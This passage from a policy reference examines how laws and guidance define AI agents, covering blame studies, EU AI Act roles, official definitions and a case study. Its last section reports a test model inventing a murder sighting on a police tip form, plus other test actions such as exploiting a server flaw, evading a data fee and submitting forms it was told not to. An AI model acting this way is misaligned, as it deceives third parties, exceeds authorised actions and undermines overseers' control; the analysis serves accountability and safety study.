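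One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, the deployer did not take over all of the AI's share. This is partly arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in 27% of the responses, the victim or the user received more fault than that arithmetic explains. Refusing to treat software as an agent therefore does not guarantee that the company deploying it will pay.

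Participants who saw more agency in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in these cases. This counts against the idea that talk of agency shifts blame, though participants were asked about the agency of everyday systems, not of the ones in the stories.

Companies do not always want to blame the agent either. Fortune (2026) reports that part of Amazon's cloud service was interrupted in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Amazon called it a "user error" and, in another statement quoted by Gizmodo, "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The users it blamed were its own engineers. Amazon had a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation because it sells the agent.

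Timaite and Castelle are right that the word "agent" can affect who gets blamed, and that a purely technical definition does nothing to prevent this. But they do not show that degrees of agency are meaningless. An inspector can count how many steps a system takes without approval, whatever anyone thinks of the system's status. Their objection works only if "agency" includes accountability, which Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude. Chan and colleagues show that the two ideas can be separated, but jurors and newspaper readers may still conflate them.

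### Licences to act

Timaite and Castelle propose that regulators use "social licensing" to manage how agency is granted. The term comes from *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024), which defines agency as a socially granted licence to act that people acquire and others monitor. California has already granted and then revoked permission for driverless cars in this way, alongside insurance rules. For the clinic, a licence might let the software move appointments but not cancel them. It might also name the person accountable for the software's mistakes and require insurance. The regulator could withdraw the licence after too many errors.

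Official licensing also addresses a problem with relying on public opinion. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) objects that if social perception determines a product's moral status, that status could depend on the size of a company's advertising budget. A regulator can ignore the advertising but then needs another basis for the decision, such as how often the software cancels the wrong appointment or whether it can exceed its permissions. These are properties of the system and its setup, so licensing depends on the kind of measurement that Timaite and Castelle criticise.

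### Three ways to look at the same system

The CSIS brief that compared company definitions is less sceptical. It accepts that technical properties matter, but argues that agency in an organisation emerges from how technology, people and institutions fit together. It distinguishes three philosophical perspectives, each leading policymakers to regulate something different.

| Lens | What policymakers regulate | Where they look for risk | Main tools |
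|---|---|---|---|
| Internalist: agency belongs to the technical system | The AI system | The model's behaviour | Benchmarks, robustness tests, technical guardrails |
| Embodied: agency depends on interaction with an environment | The platform in its physical setting | Contact with complex surroundings | Safety certification, operating limits, field trials |
| Relational: agency emerges from technology, people and institutions together | The organisation and its technology | Incentives, overreliance, lost expertise, unclear responsibility | Procurement rules, training, workflow design, rules on accountability |

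An army that buys a self-driving supply truck could use all three. Benchmarks would measure how well the truck's software recognises obstacles, and field trials would show whether the truck can cross a muddy ford. Neither would show that, without drivers on the roads, the army loses their reports of road damage.

CSIS considers the relational lens the best overall framework for defence because armed forces will mostly use agents inside command structures and planning processes. It uses the other two lenses for narrower tasks, such as testing a model or certifying a vehicle. Its relational analysis also includes engineering decisions, such as which databases a system can access, so it overlaps with the engineers' list of permissions.

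### Six questions about a planning assistant

CSIS applies the relational approach through six questions that defence agencies would answer about each system. They concern its position in the workflow, the authority people delegate to it, the structure of the team, who is accountable, how earlier design decisions shape its output, and which human routines it disrupts. CSIS's main example is an assistant that proposes courses of action to a commander. In a table, CSIS places this assistant in two hypothetical settings, a staff college that trains officers and a headquarters that plans real supply convoys.

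| Question | Staff college | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the workflow | Drafts practice plans for students to criticise | Drafts the options the commander chooses from |
| Delegated authority | None outside the exercise | Reserves trucks and fuel without approval |
| Teaming structure | One student and one assistant | Several planners and several agents that exchange results |
| Accountability | The instructor | Unsettled among the contractor, the planners, the commander and the institution |
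| Temporal scope | Old map data affects only the exercise | Map data that the contractor chose two years ago affects today's routes |
| Human practice | Students write their own plan first | Junior officers no longer write competing plans |

Suppose the assistant at headquarters sends a convoy over a bridge that closed last year. Its plans might have scored well on a benchmark because they were good for the map it had. The answers in the right-hand column suggest why nobody stopped the convoy. The assistant had already reserved the trucks, so changing the plan was inconvenient. In the past, a junior officer writing a rival plan might have phoned the engineers and learned about the bridge.

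CSIS wants agencies to find this kind of harm before they deploy a system. Officers may rely too much on a plan that looks finished, especially if they do not feel free to question it. After a few years of checking drafts, they may also lose the ability to plan without one. CSIS warns that an organisation could buy a "simple planning assistant" and discover later that the tool has changed the planning cycle and reduced debate. Its examples are hypothetical, so they show how such harm could arise but are not evidence of how often it does.

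There is better evidence that responsibility becomes unclear and that people then tend to assign more of it to the human working with the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants, of mistakes in a bank's lending team. Participants weren't told which of two teammates had caused the mistake. They held a human teammate more responsible when the other teammate was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. At headquarters, the planner who worked most closely with the assistant could therefore take the blame for map data she never chose.

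The six questions also have a gap, because they all concern the organisation that uses the system and none covers the other people the system could hurt. An agency could answer all six for the convoy without considering the villagers along its route. A seventh question about third parties would easily fix this.

### Buying and testing "agentic" systems

CSIS also uses the relational approach to explain why loose terminology is a problem for buyers. A buyer that leaves "agentic" undefined in a tender risks receiving the wrong product and attracts bids that nobody can compare. Evaluators have a similar difficulty, because the safety cases and legal reviews that apply depend on whether they regard the product as a decision support tool, an autonomous platform or a member of a team. CSIS expects agencies that are unsure how to classify the product to spend too much on testing models and too little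 on testing what happens to the organisation's decisions.

CSIS recommends that vendors supply a capability sheet for each product, using categories the government defines. Systems with high autonomy and access to critical systems would then face scenario tests, attacks by friendly testers and exercises with the staff who will use them. Simple advisory tools would need less testing. CSIS also calls for studies of how a system affects the quality and speed of decisions and the clarity of accountability. For example, an army could give an AI assistant to half of its planning teams, plant a closed bridge in the map data and compare how many teams in each half notice it.

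A vendor can accurately list the tools its product uses and the approvals it requests by default, but only the buyer can assess whether junior officers at a particular headquarters will still write their own plans, and it must do so again when the staff's habits change. Relational classification therefore takes much more work than reading a permissions list, especially for an agency with hundreds of offices.

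### Duties for developers who cannot see the office

Relational definitions are hardest to use in rules for developers. By CSIS's reasoning, the planning assistant exercises real agency at headquarters and very little at the staff college, although the software is identical. A law that required "developers of AI agents" to keep detailed logs would apply to the contractor when it supplied headquarters but not when it supplied the college. The contractor might not know whether the law applied, since a college could connect the assistant to a real supply system a year after buying it.

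Lawmakers could avoid this by tying developers' duties to things developers control, such as default permissions, logging and tests of foreseeable uses. The deployer would answer the relational questions and take on further duties when the answers changed. At headquarters, connecting the assistant to the fuel depot would then trigger a new review, regardless of which company wrote the software.

Spreading agency across an organisation can also make it easier to avoid blame. CSIS writes that responsibility for a failed plan lies with the designers who set the AI system's access, the commanders who defined its use and the institutions that arranged oversight. That is probably accurate, but after the convoy is stranded, each of them can blame the others. CSIS's question about accountability helps only if the agency names an accountable person before the assistant goes into use and gives that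 person the power to switch it off.

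## What laws and official guidance do with the term

European legislators regulated AI agents without using the term. Public bodies elsewhere have defined it, mostly in guidance, but they disagree about whether a single agent can count as "agentic AI". Osmond and Jego wrote in March 2026 that no major treaty, statute or regulation contained a widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. American contract law has a category called "electronic agent", which is older and much broader than "AI agent".

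### The EU AI Act's route

The July 2026 version of the AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The agent that returned a pair of shoes easily fits this definition, because it worked out from the receipt which order to return and its output changed the shop's records.

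According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, legislators deliberately left "agent" undefined so that they wouldn't have to update the AI Act for every new software architecture. The European Commission likewise says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose systems, as Bertuzzi reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026).

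A company's obligations then depend on its role and on what the system is for. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a company has this authority if it decides to use the system and chooses the purposes, even if it has no technical control over how the system works.

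The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It largely determines whether a system is "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

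### Wrapping another company's model in a loop

Suppose a small software firm downloads a publicly released language model, writes code that runs it in a loop, and connects it to recruitment agencies' live databases of job applicants. The firm sells the system under its own name as an assistant that answers applicants' emails and books interviews.

EU law now has two objects to regulate. The model's developer has duties for the model, and the software firm has duties as the provider of the agent. A recruitment agency that buys the agent is a deployer. Small changes in who does what lead to different roles:

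| What happens | Role under the Act |
|---|---|
| An agency connects the finished assistant to its mailbox and uses it as sold | Deployer |
| An agency writes its own loop around the same model and uses it in-house | Provider and deployer of the agent |
| An agency takes an office assistant sold only for other purposes and uses it to rank applicants | Deployer that takes on a provider's duties |
| Someone uses an agent at home to plan a holiday | Not a deployer, though the agent's provider keeps its duties |

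The second row weakens Osmond and Jego's objection that the Act misplaces responsibility when a deployer builds the loop. The company has built a new AI system and put it into service, so it is the provider of that system. The European Commission gives the similar example of an organisation that develops a chatbot for its own use. The objection is stronger for liability, which the Act's roles do not settle.

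The outcome in the third row is uncertain because it can depend on how the seller markets the assistant. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. But if the seller presents the assistant as suitable for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude hiring, the assistant's purpose already includes hiring, and the seller has the high-risk duties from the start. Prohibiting use for hiring in the terms of service does not remove those duties if the advertisements show a recruiter using the product. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may make the allocation of duties easier to predict.

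Two roles also leave out some companies that matter. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the ones in the Act. The Act does give general responsibilities to companies that supply tools and services for high-risk systems, so the company that runs the applicant database might have to cooperate with the software firm if the agent ranks applicants. It probably would not have to if the agent only books interviews, even though it may control what the agent can delete in both cases.

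Knowledge of the risks is also spread along the chain, as Reed, Austria and colleagues explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a Microsoft-funded study of British and EU rules. They call the company that adapts a model for a particular use the "deployer" and the company that then uses it the "user". In the recruitment example, the model's developer may know that the model sometimes invents job titles, but not that anyone relies on it to read CVs. The agency knows how much a rejection matters to an applicant, but may not know about the invented titles.

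Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also hold the other companies in the chain to account according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The analysis would then include what the developer knew. It would also take longer than looking up who sold the product, because an investigator would have to establish these four things about every company.

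### Purpose and permissions

The software firm's interview assistant can probably stay out of the high-risk category. The Act has an exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft applies that exception to a system that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs. Booking interviews seems no more influential than writing job descriptions.

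If the firm gives the assistant's account the right to delete any applicant's record, the assistant is still not high-risk, because its purpose has not changed. If the firm instead keeps the account read-only and adds a feature that ranks applicants, the system becomes high-risk. The Act therefore imposes lighter duties for the agent that can erase the whole database than for the one that can only read it.

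This is sensible for the harm that the hiring rules address, because a biased ranking can keep someone from getting a job without changing any records. For an accidental deletion, the priorities should be reversed. If an agent talks to people and its purpose is not on the list, the main duty under the Act is to disclose that it is an AI system. The Act also bans some practices, including harmful manipulation, but not accidental deletion.

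Other EU laws cover part of the gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* matches common types of agent to the laws that their actions trigger. Data protection law applies to a customer service agent that looks up orders, and the Cyber Resilience Act can apply to a coding agent whose code ends up in a digital product. The paper concludes that a provider's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A company that wants to comply therefore has to start with something close to the engineers' list of permissions, even though permissions do not determine whether an agent is classed as high-risk.

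Osmond and Jego also object that the ideas of intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" do not suit a system whose steps nobody can predict. But a provider can foresee a type of mistake without foreseeing each step. The software firm cannot know which email its assistant will misread, though it can expect that an assistant with mailbox access will occasionally send one applicant's file to another.

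The definition of misuse has a narrower problem, because it covers only uses outside the intended purpose that result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the interview assistant deletes old applications because its model inferred that a smaller database is faster to search, no person has misused it and no other system has interfered. The definition does not clearly cover this risk, though a provider should still consider it.

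Agents can also change after their release. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. Suppose the ranking agent saves notes about which applicants recruiters liked, and after six months it favours graduates of two universities. This may require a new assessment if the provider had not planned for such notes. If it had, the change may not count as a substantial modification, although the agent could still break the rules on bias. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That would rule out some hiring agents that learn from feedback, at least until their providers can record what changed and why.

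### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. An independent guide of the same name lists eleven changes, none of which defines an agent. They include the later deadlines, two new prohibitions and stronger enforcement powers.

An amendment now gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive power to supervise a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a model developer that sold its own interview assistant, while a national authority would supervise the small software firm selling a nearly identical product. The two supervisors could reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

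The European Commission's most specific advice about agents is in its transparency guidelines of 20 July 2026. Since 2 August, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The Commission adds that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". An agent that phones a restaurant would have to say that it is software and whom it is booking for. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, it should build the disclosure into the agent's architecture. Calls between machines are exempt if the output is not meant to reach a person.

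This advice mainly helps third parties, such as the restaurant's staff. It also addresses a gap, because most of the agents Staufer and colleagues studied had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default. It may disadvantage the principal, who might not want to give her name to every business her agent contacts.

The duty to name the principal also has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. In its own summary of the provision, the Commission says providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention a principal. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

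The extra duty also depends on whether a system is an agent, a term the Act does not define. Suppose a price comparison website has a chatbot that recommends washing machines, and the owner then lets it place orders. A shopper would benefit from knowing whether the chatbot acts for her, the website or a manufacturer that pays commission. But the provider first has to decide whether a chatbot with one ordering tool is an agent, and the provider has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

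### How other public bodies use the words

Official definitions outside the Act vary in what they require and in whether a single agent can meet them. Osmond and Jego quote most of the wording in the table below. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, summarises its February 2026 paper in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. The Singapore wording comes from Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026).

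| Body | Operative words | Can a single agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2026) | AI agents "perceive and act on their environment"; agentic AI generally means "multiple co-ordinated AI agents" | As an AI agent, yes; as agentic AI, generally not |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Agentic AI works by "coordinating multiple agents" | Not as agentic AI |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | A system that "integrates large language models with other tools" | Yes |
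| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023) | No separate term; people and AI can work together in ways "from fully autonomous to fully manual" | The question does not arise |
| New South Wales (2025) | An AI agent "adapts continuously through learning" | Yes |
| Singapore (2026) | Systems that "plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives" | Apparently yes |

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* is descriptive and imposes no duties. According to its abstract, the paper collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and matches them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The summary mentions security, privacy and accuracy as areas that need work, and it suggests that future classifications could separate systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. It also describes agentic AI as "socio-technical",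 meaning that its value and risks depend partly on the people and institutions around it, much as the relational definitions hold.

The two data protection authorities are more specific about harm. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns organisations about agents with overly broad purposes, agents with access to more personal data than they need, and a rapid increase in automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns that an agent might find new uses for personal data. If the recruitment agency's assistant collected phone numbers to arrange interviews and then used them to look up applicants' social media accounts, warnings from both authorities would apply. They would be much less relevant if the assistant spent a year's advertising budget in one night, because that mistake need not involve personal data. Both authorities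 focus on personal data because that is their remit, so a company that used only its data protection regulator's guidance would get an incomplete list of harms.

NIST, the American standards institute, published its risk management framework in 2023. The framework relies heavily on testing systems throughout their life. Osmond and Jego doubt that this works for agents, because testers usually compare an output with a known correct answer and an agent can take a different path each time. Their criticism is fair for tests that score one answer at a time, but testers can also check the result of the whole task. For example, they could run the interview assistant 1,000 times on a copy of the database and count the runs in which a record disappeared, whichever path the assistant took.

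The New South Wales guidance separates agents from basic automation and from ordinary generative AI, and describes agents that act "with little or no human input". A state department that read it literally might exclude an agent that keeps no notes between sessions, because it does not keep learning, or one that asks for approval at each step. New Zealand's July 2025 advice to businesses avoids both problems. It describes agentic AI as a system that uses the tools available to it to perform tasks "on behalf of a user or another system". This description includes the principal, the user or system the agent acts for, and "another system" also covers chains of agents in which the person who gave the first instruction is hard to find.

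Singapore has a general AI framework and a separate one for agentic AI, which it released on 22 January 2026. Osmond and Jego's paper is dated about two months after that release, but it assesses the second edition of the general framework, from 2020, which classifies systems partly by whether a human can override them. Their criticisms of the older text, including its statement that an AI system can have "full control", are therefore not evidence about the newer one.

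In the wording that Raji and Bashir quote, the 2026 framework says there is no consensus on what defines an agent. It describes agentic AI as systems that use AI agents, which is circular on its own, and then lists common features of agents. They usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Its examples of actions are searching the web and creating files. The description does not require agents to learn or to cooperate with each other, so a single coding agent that retains nothing between sessions would fit.

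Raji and Bashir thought this was the only formal framework devoted to agentic AI, although New South Wales had published its guidance on agents three months earlier. They may not have counted that guidance as a framework, but the omission shows how easily a search for "agentic AI" can miss rules about "AI agents".

### When "agentic AI" means several agents

The OECD and the European Data Protection Supervisor reserve "agentic AI" for groups of cooperating agents. A 2025 report on Europe's agentic AI industry, published by the European Commission, does the same, calling agentic AI "a multi-agent system". Restricting the term this way does little harm in a descriptive paper, but it could have a large effect in a legal rule.

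Suppose a city uses the term "agentic AI" as these three documents do, and requires anyone who operates it in a public service to keep full logs and name a person who can stop the system. The rule would apply to a department with two agents that exchange messages to plan street cleaning and send a proposed schedule to a manager, but not to a department with a single agent that can change every resident's tax record.

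The number of agents is also easy to change. Software for tax records might use one agent to propose a correction and another to check it. The vendor could combine both jobs in one set of instructions and call the result a single agent. The software would have the same permissions but would no longer need logs. The vendor might not even need to change the software, because a program that calls the same model twice with different instructions could reasonably count as one agent or two.

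The distinction has some value because, when several agents divide a task, errors are harder to trace to an instruction, and a person who stops one agent may leave the others running. The OECD defines "AI agents" separately, so a drafter who followed its terminology could write a rule for both. The risk is that a drafter will use the more fashionable term and assume that it includes the other.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would classify several AI systems together as a single system if they feed into one another's decisions, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The tax software would therefore get the same classification before and after the vendor merged its two agents.

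### Redesigning a product to avoid a rule

Companies have an incentive to keep their products outside any legal category that brings extra duties. The maker of the hiring software, for example, could sell it as four modules, one each to extract text from CVs, compare skills with the job description, calculate a score and draft the rejection letters. It could then argue that each module performs a narrow procedural task.

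As Freshfields explains, the Commission's draft would not allow this. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about an applicant, the whole combination is high-risk, and the same applies to agents that coordinate their actions. A component can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A module that books meeting rooms would probably qualify, but the one that extracts text from CVs probably would not, because the score depends on the extracted text.

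Under the draft, a hiring system also remains high-risk when a recruiter has to confirm every rejection, because her involvement does not change what the system is for. This is an advantage over a rule based on levels of autonomy. Companies can still use human involvement to argue that a system does only preparatory work, so they will probably test that boundary instead.

Numerical thresholds are more exact but easier to stay under. Under the Act, developers have extra duties for "systemic risk" if they use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ and have a model that is almost as capable. The Act therefore also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold. In its answer about agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. The threshold gives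 most developers a clear answer. The power to designate discourages them from training a model to fit just beneath it, but it also means that a developer below the threshold cannot be completely sure the extra duties won't apply.

### Whether the law needs a definition of "agent"

A broad definition lasts longer than a narrow one. The AI Act became law in August 2024, when most people still used language models through a chat window, yet its definition of an AI system covers the coding agents of 2026 without amendment. If legislators had defined agents by the products of that time, they might have required persistent memory or excluded tools that write their own programs. The Commission can also publish guidance faster than legislators can amend a statute.

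Such a definition, however, creates no duties specific to agents. A provider cannot learn from it whether its agent may spend money without approval, how quickly someone must be able to stop the agent, or whether the agent may create others. The Future Society, a policy organisation that *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites, concluded that the technical standards for the Act will probably not fully address the risks from agents. When the Commission wanted agents to name their principals, it had to use the term "agent" even though it was undefined.

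With a narrow definition, a legislature could write those duties directly. It could require a spending limit for every system that calls tools in a loop and pursues a goal over several steps. Companies and inspectors would know exactly what the law required, but companies would also know how to avoid it. A vendor could replace the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of ten model calls, which many engineers would call a workflow, and drop the spending limit while keeping the system's access to the bank account.

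The two approaches are easier to combine when a law answers one narrow question. According to Reed and colleagues, a United Nations model law on automated contracting makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. The rule can cover both simple scripts and advanced agents because its single consequence suits both. Under this rule, the baker would have to pay for the accidental order of 5,000 kilograms of flour unless the mill should have noticed that something was wrong.

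The same safety requirement rarely suits every system. An agent that manages a hospital's supplies might need an emergency stop with a trained supervisor, but a script that reorders flour does not. A safety law that uses a broad term therefore needs a second test to decide who has the heavier duties.

### Schuett's alternative

Schuett's 2021 proposal was about the term "artificial intelligence", but it applies to "agent" as well. He argued that no existing definition of AI meets the requirements of a good legal definition, which should be precise, understandable and practical to apply, and should not cover much more than the risk in question. Lawmakers should instead define the particular designs, uses and capabilities that cause the risk. For agents, the three could produce rules like these:

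| Basis | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | If a program runs a model's output as commands without human review, the operator must log every command | A vendor can add an approval step that nobody reads |
| Use | Anyone who sells software for ranking job applicants must test it for bias | It does not reach an agent that erases a florist's accounts |
| Capability | No software may erase customer records without separate approval | It also covers old clean-up scripts |

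After a faulty deletion at the recruitment agency, an investigator would look in a different place under each rule. Under the rule about design, she would turn to the logs and the company that wrote the loop. Under the rule about capability, she would turn to whoever granted the account its permissions. Under the rule about use, she would ask what the software was for, and she might close the case if it only booked interviews.

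The third rule's weakness seems the least serious. If an old clean-up script can erase every customer's record, requiring approval for it as well does little harm and may prevent an accident. But an inspector would have to test for such capabilities, as the dental clinic's backup script showed.

Existing laws already use parts of this approach. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is based on a use, driving, and Reed and colleagues describe its certification scheme as including something like a driving test for the vehicle. The EU's AI Act uses a broad term to set its scope and a list of uses to assign its heaviest duties. It takes models' capabilities into account through the Commission's power to designate them, but a deployed system's permissions do not determine whether it is high-risk.

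Lists of dangerous uses need regular updates. The AI Act provides for an annual review of its high-risk list, and the Commission can add new uses under certain conditions without a full legislative procedure. It might use that power to add agents that decide who gets a particular public service. It would find it much harder to add agents that can erase or pay out large amounts in any sector, because that is a capability, not a use. A rule about that capability would probably need a new act of the European Parliament and the Council.

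## One incident analysed under each definition

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The published accounts agree on most of the facts. The tip did little damage, so no single harm is the obvious one to analyse first.

### The test and the false tip

Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a tip form and came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for help with open cases. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to ABC News'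 *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The page contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the name and contact fields were blank, so the police could not have called the supposed witness back.

The model had live internet access and could submit forms. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general. No account of the test mentions a person approving submissions.

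Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing records of old tests. The review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations and only later covered tests in which the model was supposed to have internet access (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic stopped the test the day it found the tip and told the police on 7 October. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, gives the date as 8 October, but ABC News and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* give the 7th, and Novaknown reports that Anthropic and the police met on the 8th.

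Officers then found the tip in their records. The notification email had gone to spam, and no homicide investigator had received it. The police said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other actions, such as running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around a fee for data. Some cases involved American government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact minimal, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such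 behaviour.

### The definitions applied

The table is this reference's own application of the definitions, and their authors might disagree with some of the verdicts.

| Definition | Is the system an agent? | Harm that comes first | Who is affected | Who must act or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of agency | To a considerable degree, though it planned little | Automated tips gradually swamp public tip lines | The police and everyone who relies on them | Anthropic, which set the level of autonomy, and regulators |
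| Values, risks and benefits | Yes, a multi-step agent | A falsehood enters police records | The victim's family, detectives, people near the named street | Mainly the developer, though the list of values does not say |
| Goal pursuit | Doubtful | The model may finish tasks whatever the consequences | Potentially everyone, if more capable models do the same | Anthropic, which trained the model |
| Acting for a principal | Yes in the economic sense, no in law | The system does something its principal did not want | Anthropic, then the police | Anthropic, as principal |
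| Software architecture | Yes | The system writes to a stranger's database | The owner of any website it can reach | Whoever let the test submit forms |
| Social relations | Not to the police, who hold the company responsible | Police trust anonymous witnesses less | Witnesses, families, detectives | Anthropic, and the police for their own checks |
| EU roles | The Act has no such category, but it is an AI system | Officers do not know that software wrote the tip | Anyone who reads the tip | Anthropic, as provider and probably deployer |

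The system ranks high for autonomy and low for effect on the scales for degrees of agency. Anthropic did not specify the task, and the user-role scale would put the test at level 5, with Anthropic as an observer who read the logs ten weeks late. But the system might get only E.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, the same as ChatGPT-3.5, because one tip has a limited effect and depends on the officers who read it. An analyst who sorted incidents by efficacy could easily skip this one.

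If a system visited 10,000 pages a day and one page in 1,000 had a form for reporting crimes, it could send ten false reports a day. According to Landymore, the police were alarmed that automated tools might add to their backlog. The AI Agent Index would not have helped them find the system, because Anthropic was using the system only internally.

The values-based list makes it quicker to identify the people this incident could have harmed. Truthfulness is the first value that applies, because the model invented a sighting, and the list also includes safety and trust. If detectives had believed the tip, they might have questioned people living on the named street or given the victim's family false hope.

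The goal-based definition is the hardest to apply here. Nothing in the incident suggests that the model understood how to gain power, so there is no reason to place it in the class that worries Carlsmith. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the actions it reported to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The tip fits this explanation poorly, because no instruction prohibited the model from submitting the form. Novaknown reports that Anthropic also believes the model was only producing example content. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists reinforcement learning among the model's training methods. That training may have strengthened a tendency to finish tasks, but one tip is not enough evidence to conclude that it did.

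Anthropic could apply a version of Kenton and colleagues' causal test by running the model on two private copies of the police page, one stating that detectives read every tip and the other that the form is a dummy for testing software. If the model submitted the dummy form in 90 runs out of 100 and the other form in 5, it probably treated the real page as an exercise when it submitted the tip in July. If it submitted both equally often, its behaviour would not depend on what a false tip does to the police. The model would then look less like an agent under the causal definition, at least with respect to its effects on the police, even though the police would have more reason to worry about it.

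Anthropic was the developer, deployer and principal, so most of the usual arguments about dividing responsibility do not arise. The remaining question is whether the model exceeded its authority. Its instructions, read literally, allowed the tip. But a temporary worker asked to try out websites without doing anything destructive would probably realise that she should not pose as a murder witness, and agency law expects a human agent to interpret instructions that sensibly. An analyst who starts with the principal's interests would still consider the effect on the police only late in the analysis, because they were third parties.

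The engineers' definition leads to the most practical advice. No public account describes the harness in detail, but the model must have had some tool for submitting forms, and the test let it use that tool on live websites. A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Novaknown reports that in a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. A block on submissions does not depend on what the model expects. Rijo writes that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in its report, which is encouraging, although known cases are easier to block than new ones.

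On the relational view, the police's response matters more than the software. They addressed their demands to "technology companies", so they did not treat Claude as the party that had to answer. Novaknown's headline comes closer to what Timaite and Castelle fear, because it presents Claude as a subordinate who was given an order and filed a fake tip, though the article blames Anthropic. The relational view also draws attention to the tip line, which works only if officers take anonymous strangers seriously. If false tips from machines led the police to require names, witnesses who feared revenge might stay silent.

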